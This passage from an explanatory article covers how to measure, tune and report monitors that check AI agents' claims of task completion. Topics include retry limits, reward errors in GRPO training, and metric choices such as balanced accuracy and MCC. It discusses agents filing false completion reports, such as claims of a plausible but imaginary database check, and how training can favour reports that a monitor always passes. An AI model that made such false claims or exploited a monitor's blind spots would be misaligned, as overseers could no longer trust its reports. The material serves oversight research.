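The formula assumes that every task is equally hard. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes late passes less trustworthy than early ones. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts at half its tasks and never at the other half. A pass on the first attempt is correct 79% of the time. A pass on the fifth attempt, after four flags, is correct less than 1% of the time, because almost all the tasks still being retried are impossible for the agent.

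This variation can be large. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B solved problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, in 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them within ten attempts, but it solved 61%. It almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Stroebl and colleagues found that when wrong results carry a penalty, the best number of attempts is often below ten. An operator could therefore limit retries and hand the task to a person once the agent reaches the limit.

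A monitor can also make results worse when the agent gets only one attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Iyengar found that an agent solved 32.5% of problems in one attempt. Delivering only the patches that a language model monitor scored above 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because the monitor rejected some correct patches. That could still be worthwhile if a wrong patch does enough harm. With two attempts, a lenient threshold worked better than none, and with four or more, a stricter threshold did.

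Choosing the attempt with the highest score requires no fixed threshold, but it relies on the top scores being accurate. Iyengar tested a score that combines several weaker judges and reward models. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the top-scored answer was correct 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers selected by judges' verdicts. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the top-scored answer was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for answers selected by a single judge's verdict.

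### Training on a monitor's verdicts

The same calculation applies when developers train an agent on runs that a monitor passes. With the success rate and monitor from the retrying example, four in five training examples would be false completions. Reinforcement learning differs in that it also uses verdicts to make flagged behaviour less likely.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed how errors in the reward affect GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If w is the model's share of wrong answers, it changes at the rate

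dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear. If J is zero, the model doesn't improve, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. Errors in the reward thus slow learning without changing where it ends, as long as J stays above zero. Late in training, halving J roughly doubles the time needed to reach a given low error rate, if the false alarm rate stays the same.

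Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs while adding random errors to the rewards. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

Random errors are easier to learn from than a real monitor's errors, because a real monitor may pass the same kind of false report every time. Suppose the earlier monitor always passes reports that describe a plausible but imaginary database check. These false reports are always rewarded, while true completions are rewarded only 90% of the time. J for this kind of report is therefore −0.1, even though the monitor's overall J is 0.7. By the logic of Rad and colleagues' model, training would favour such reports over true completions.

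Experiments with persistent errors have had mixed results. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites work by Plesner and colleagues in which training tolerated up to 15% random errors with little loss. It also cites experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which systematically accepting certain wrong answers to arithmetic problems had effects ranging from a lower plateau to a collapse in performance.

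Zhang measured how errors that occur naturally in a coding benchmark affect training. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 250 programming tasks for 400 steps. In five runs, the reward came from the benchmark's original tests, about three per task, and in five others it came from about 105 extra tests per task. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points, but the models trained with the extra tests were only 0.2 points better on new tasks, and the 95% upper limit on their advantage was 0.75 points.

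About 48% of the programs that earned rewards by passing the weak original tests but failed the extra ones were definitely wrong. The wrong programs' share of the rewards did not grow during training, and the untrained model had already made the same mistakes, so training doesn't seem to have taught the model to exploit the tests. Larger models or longer training might give a different result.

Zhang could also predict which tasks would reward wrong programs. Before training, the model wrote 16 solutions to each task, and Zhang counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the amount of wrongly rewarded work during training. A developer could run the same check on a success monitor by labelling a few claims from each type of task, then improve the monitor where it passes the most false completions.

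The developer also needs a measure of success that is not part of the reward. In Zhang's experiment, judging progress by the original tests would have overestimated the model by 8.4 points. For an agent, this measure could be a check of the final state, or human labels on a random sample of claims made after training.

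## Reporting an evaluation of a monitor

Operators often choose a monitor from someone else's published test, then use its error rates to set a threshold, plan reviews or correct a success rate. They can do this only if the report lets them recalculate the results for their own agents, costs and base rate.

### What a report needs

1. The report should name the positive class, because swapping the classes changes many measures. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give a table of 1,000 cases whose F1 is 0.73 if the rare class is the positive one and 0.98 if the common class is.
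2. It should give the numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes. Readers can calculate every other rate from these counts and check the arithmetic. For example, accuracy must lie between sensitivity and specificity, and the base rate must equal (accuracy − specificity) / (sensitivity − specificity). For the earlier monitor, this is (0.893 − 0.90) / (0.80 − 0.90), or 7%. With accuracy rounded to 0.89, the base rate could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, so the formula can't replace the counts.
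3. Sensitivity and specificity need separate intervals, because an overall error rate can hide a one-sided monitor. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short answers against lists of required points. It was wrong on 4.7% of points overall, but it accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected only 0.1% of those present.
4. If the monitor gives scores, the report should include the ROC curve or the number of true and false completions at each score. Operators with different costs can then choose their own threshold.
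5. The report should explain how the tester chose the threshold and on which data. In a simulation by Baygin and colleagues, a miss cost 20 times as much as a false alarm. The threshold with the best F1 cost 73% more than one chosen to catch at least 95% of positives. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of language-model judges, recommends repeating the final comparison on data that played no part in the tuning.
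6. The test set's base rate shows how far the test differs from deployment. The report should also explain how the tester selected the claims and whether they include admitted failures, which are easier to spot.
7. Predictive values at several plausible base rates are more useful than one pair from the test set, since readers may know their own base rate only roughly.
8. The report should state who or what produced the reference labels, whether labellers saw the monitor's verdicts and how often they agreed.
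9. Abstentions and unreadable verdicts need their own counts. In Zhu's test, 30 of 210 answers had no readable verdict, including all 14 answers to each of two questions. The published error rates therefore don't cover those questions at all.
10. Results should be separate for each agent and type of task. On biology questions, Fiedler found that the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 (interval 0.28 to 0.49) on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.25) on answers by Gemma 3 12B. A combined figure would hide the fact that the judge may have been guessing on Gemma's answers.

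### The dispute over single numbers

Often one monitor has the higher sensitivity and another the higher specificity, so the two rates alone don't show which is better. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, therefore recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. It equals (J + 1)/2, where J is Youden's J, so both measures rank monitors in the same order. Balanced accuracy also stays the same if the test set's base rate changes or the positive and negative classes are swapped.

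In the paper's main example, two judges look for policy violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 (8.3%) are violations. The table includes κ and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between verdicts and labels, both calculated from the published counts.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, out of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, out of 917 | 133 | 69 |
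| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Cohen's κ | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| MCC | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Judge B has higher accuracy and F1, but Collot and colleagues call Judge A the better judge because it has higher balanced accuracy. Their argument is about comparing models, where a judge with a higher Youden's J preserves more of the true difference between them.

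They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, each of which ranked five models. In 75% of the choices, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked the models best. The figure was 71% for the average of the two classes' F1 scores, 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulation drew hit rates and false alarm rates at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing. The advantage of balanced accuracy may be smaller when choosing between competent monitors.

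The main objection is that balanced accuracy has a built-in cost ratio. Choosing by it minimises the sum of the miss rate and the false alarm rate. This also minimises expected cost only if

C_miss / C_FA = (1 − π)/π.

Accuracy gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight. At a base rate of 8.3%, a miss would need 11 times the weight of a false alarm for violations and non-violations to count equally overall. Judge A catches 16 more violations than Judge B but raises 64 more false alarms, so on this test set Judge A is better if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

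In deployment, which judge is better also depends on the base rate. Suppose the judges were used as success monitors and kept their error rates, and a false alarm cost $5 and a miss $95, as in the earlier example. At a base rate of 7%, Judge A would cost $2.28 per claim and Judge B $3.23. At 1%, Judge A would cost $0.95, no better than reviewing nothing, and Judge B $0.78. Each judge's balanced accuracy would be the same at both base rates.

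The judges also differ more in threshold than in discrimination. Their d′ values are about 1.8 and 1.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only 83 violations. If both judges provide scores, adjusting their thresholds might matter more than choosing between the judges.

Even for comparing agents, J is an incomplete guide. It measures how much of the gap remains, but false alarms also add noise to the flag rates. If f is the flag rate,

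MCC = J × √(π(1 − π) / (f(1 − f))),

and the number of verdicts needed to detect a small gap is proportional to 1/MCC². To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between base rates of 7% and 12%, a tester would need about 2,700 verdicts per agent from Judge A and 2,800 from Judge B. Judge A's higher J therefore gives it almost no advantage.

In Collot and colleagues' second example, violations make up 20% of responses. One judge catches 25% of the violations and raises false alarms on 2.5% of the other responses, while a second catches 20% and raises no false alarms. The first has the higher balanced accuracy (0.61 compared with 0.60), but the second would need about 25% fewer verdicts to detect a small gap.

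Like F1 and κ, MCC has the drawback of changing with the base rate, as the earlier monitor with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity shows.

| Base rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Cohen's κ | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 7% | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 0.4% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.51 describe the same monitor, but a reader who saw them in different papers could conclude that the first came from a much better monitor. The F1 formula also leaves out correct passes. Baygin and colleagues give an example with 90 hits, 10 misses and 10 false alarms, in which F1 is 0.90 whether there are no correct passes or 10,000. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) reports misses separately because two models with similar F1 scores can miss very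 different numbers of relevant studies. Judges A and B also have similar F1 scores, 0.45 and 0.47, but A has 20 misses and B has 36.

Cohen's κ is better suited to measuring agreement between two annotators, neither of whom is necessarily right. Even then, it should be reported with the raw agreement. Baygin and colleagues show two tables that both have 85% agreement but have κ values of 0.70 and 0.32. The second value is lower because nearly all the labels in that table belong to one class. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with 80% agreement between judge and experts but a κ of 0.59.

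It seems best to report sensitivity and specificity first, then one summary that fits the purpose. For an operator, that summary is the expected cost or net benefit at stated costs and a stated base rate. Balanced accuracy is reasonable for a first comparison of judges that will score benchmarks, provided each judge's error rates are similar across agents. Collot and colleagues themselves advise readers to look at the four confusion-matrix counts as well, and accept that a safety team may care most about catching violations.

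### How many labelled claims a test needs

To estimate a sensitivity of Se to within d on either side, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

1.96² × Se(1 − Se) / d²

false completions. For a sensitivity of 0.80 and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 246. The table shows how many randomly chosen claims would contain that many on average.

| Margin | False completions | Claims at a 12% base rate | Claims at 7% | Claims at 0.4% |
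|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 62 | 520 | 890 | 15,500 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 2,050 | 3,500 | 61,500 |
| ±3 points | 683 | 5,700 | 9,800 | 171,000 |

About half of all samples of 3,500 claims would contain fewer than 246 false completions. The tester needs about 3,800 claims to have a 90% chance of getting at least 246.

A random sample of this size measures specificity much more precisely, to within about one percentage point if it is 0.90. That precision is useful because the positive predictive value depends mainly on specificity when false completions are rare.

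To reduce the number of claims they must label, testers often enrich the sample by drawing more heavily from claims that are likely to be false. Taking more of the claims that the monitor flagged hardly helps to estimate sensitivity, because the misses are among the claims it passed. For the earlier monitor, even the best division between flagged and passed claims needs about 3,200 labels, compared with 3,500 for a random sample.

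A signal separate from the monitor works better. Suppose a rough database check flags 20% of claims and catches 90% of false completions, and its mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's. If the tester draws 60% of the labelled claims from the flagged ones, about 1,760 labels are enough. The tester then has to weight each labelled claim by the number of claims it represents.

Evaluators can also use task type to choose what to sample. In Advani's customer-service data, the airline and retail tasks contain 98% of the false completions and have a combined base rate of about 12%. Sampling only those tasks would take about 2,100 labels but would provide no information about telecom.

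Because the monitor's error rates are unknown at the start, a small pilot helps with planning. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten examples of each class, then calculating how to divide the remaining labels. Their method is for correcting a success rate, so a tester who mainly wants to measure sensitivity will need more false completions than this calculation gives.

Repeated runs of the same task provide less information than the same number of different tasks. Suppose 246 false completions come from about 50 tasks, with five runs each, and the monitor's verdicts on runs of the same task are correlated at 0.3. By the earlier formula for clustered samples, the variance increases by a factor of 2.2, which widens the margin of error from 5 points to 7.4.

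The tester can account for this by resampling whole tasks instead of individual runs when calculating the interval. Zhu resampled the 13 questions that had readable verdicts and got an interval of 2.6% to 6.9% for the judge's 4.7% error rate. Treating all 1,800 verdicts as independent would have given about 3.7% to 5.7%. Even the wider interval is only approximate, because there were so few questions.

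Small samples also require a suitable formula for the confidence interval. If a monitor catches 20 of 20 false completions, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity runs from 84% to 100%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities and tends to be cautious, runs from 83% to 100%. Either would be sensible if the claims are independent.

### What carries over from medicine

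Medical researchers have a checklist for this kind of report, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD), first published in 2003. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) updated it to 30 items, most of which have a close equivalent for success monitors.

| STARD item | Equivalent for a success monitor |
|---|---|
| Intended use and role of the test | Live check, benchmark scoring or training filter, and whether a person reviews the flags |
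| How researchers selected participants | Which agents, tasks and dates, and whether the sample is random |
| The test, in enough detail to repeat it | Model version, prompt, settings, tools and evidence |
| Reference standard and reasons for choosing it | Check of the final state, human labels or both |
| Cut-offs, and whether researchers set them in advance | Flagging threshold and the data behind it |
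| What test readers and assessors knew | Whether annotators saw the monitor's verdicts, and whether the monitor saw the goal state |
| Unclear and missing results | Abstentions, unreadable verdicts and ambiguous closing messages |
| Severity of disease | Mix of blatant and subtle false completions |
| Time between the test and the reference standard | Time between the claim and the check of the environment |
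| Flow diagram and table of results | Number of runs at each stage and the four counts |

The item on timing is easy to overlook, but it matters because a booking, for example, can change between the agent's claim and the annotator's check. The items on protocols and funding also apply, since a company that sells a monitor has an interest in how well it scores. Patients' age and sex have no direct counterpart, though a description of the agents and tasks serves a similar purpose.

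The EQUATOR Network lists STARD-AI, the current AI extension of the STARD guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies, as published on 15 September 2025 (*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, 2025). *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues, 2026) reports that STARD-AI adds items on where the data came from and how researchers divided them, which version of the model they tested, how they ran it and how they turned its output into a decision. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* (Barioni, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) also mentions annotation, testing on outside data and fairness.

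All of these apply to success monitors, although fairness has to be adapted. For example, a monitor might raise more false alarms on conversations in one language than in another. For general-purpose models, Kachmar and colleagues also recommend reporting the exact model identifier, the date of access, the prompts and the results of repeated runs. This matters because a provider can change a hosted model without changing its name.

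A checklist improves a report only if people follow it. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 ultrasound studies reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* warns that STARD-AI's length may discourage its use. Even a complete report can describe a badly designed test, so medicine uses separate tools to judge the risk of bias. The newest, QUADAS-3, assesses each accuracy estimate instead of the whole study. That suits monitors, because a paper may have sound labels for one agent and doubtful ones for another.

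### An example report

The monitor and all the figures below are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Flags completion claims by two customer-service agents for human review |
| Positive class | False completion |
| Monitor | One language model reads the transcript and the booking record. The appendix gives the model version, date, prompt and settings. |
| Sample | 4,120 random runs from September, one per customer. Of these, 3,600 ended in a completion claim, 460 in an admitted failure or hand-off and 60 in an unclear message. The results cover the 3,600 claims. |
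| Labels | Two annotators compared each claim with a copy of the database saved when the agent finished. They didn't see the monitor's verdicts. They agreed on 97% of claims (κ = 0.77), and a third person settled the rest. |
| Threshold | Score of 0.30 or more, set in advance on 1,000 other claims to flag about 15% |
| Counts | 202 hits, 50 misses, 335 false alarms, 3,013 correct passes |
| Base rate | 252 of 3,600 (7.0%) |
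| Sensitivity | 0.80 (95% Wilson interval 0.75 to 0.85) |
| Specificity | 0.90 (0.89 to 0.91) |
| Other thresholds | A stricter one gives a hit rate of 0.60 and a false alarm rate of 0.04. A looser one gives 0.90 and 0.21. AUROC is 0.93. |
| Flags that are correct | 14% at a 2% base rate, 38% at 7%, 52% at 12% |
| Passed claims that are false | 0.4% at a 2% base rate, 1.6% at 7%, 2.9% at 12% |
| Abstentions | 72, counted as flags (11 hits and 61 false alarms). Counting them as passes gives a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.92. |
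| Cost | $1.78 per claim if a false alarm costs $5 and a miss $95, compared with $4.65 for reviewing everything and $6.65 for reviewing nothing |

| Agent and task | False completions caught | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, airline | 45 of 54 | 0.83 (0.71 to 0.91) | 0.89 |
| Agent A, retail | 62 of 72 | 0.86 (0.76 to 0.92) | 0.91 |
| Agent B, airline | 31 of 45 | 0.69 (0.54 to 0.80) | 0.89 |
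| Agent B, retail | 64 of 81 | 0.79 (0.69 to 0.86) | 0.91 |

An operator who uses only Agent B on airline tasks shouldn't assume a sensitivity of 80%. The estimate for that group is 69%, and 45 false completions are too few to tell whether the difference is real. The operator could label more claims from that group before relying on the monitor.

### Signs that a published figure is unreliable

- The paper gives only accuracy or F1, with neither the counts nor the base rate.
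- It uses "false positive" without naming the positive class.
- The accuracy lies outside the range between sensitivity and specificity, although all three supposedly come from the same test.
- The sensitivity is close to 100% but rests on a couple of dozen false completions.
- The developers tuned the prompt or threshold on the same claims that they used for the final result.
- The annotators saw the monitor's reasoning before they chose their labels.
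- The number of claims shrinks between the description of the test and the results, with no explanation.
- The paper presents a reliability coefficient as if it measured the monitor's accuracy. In Zhu's test, one such coefficient, KR-20, was 0.52 both for the judge's verdicts and for verdicts with no errors at all.
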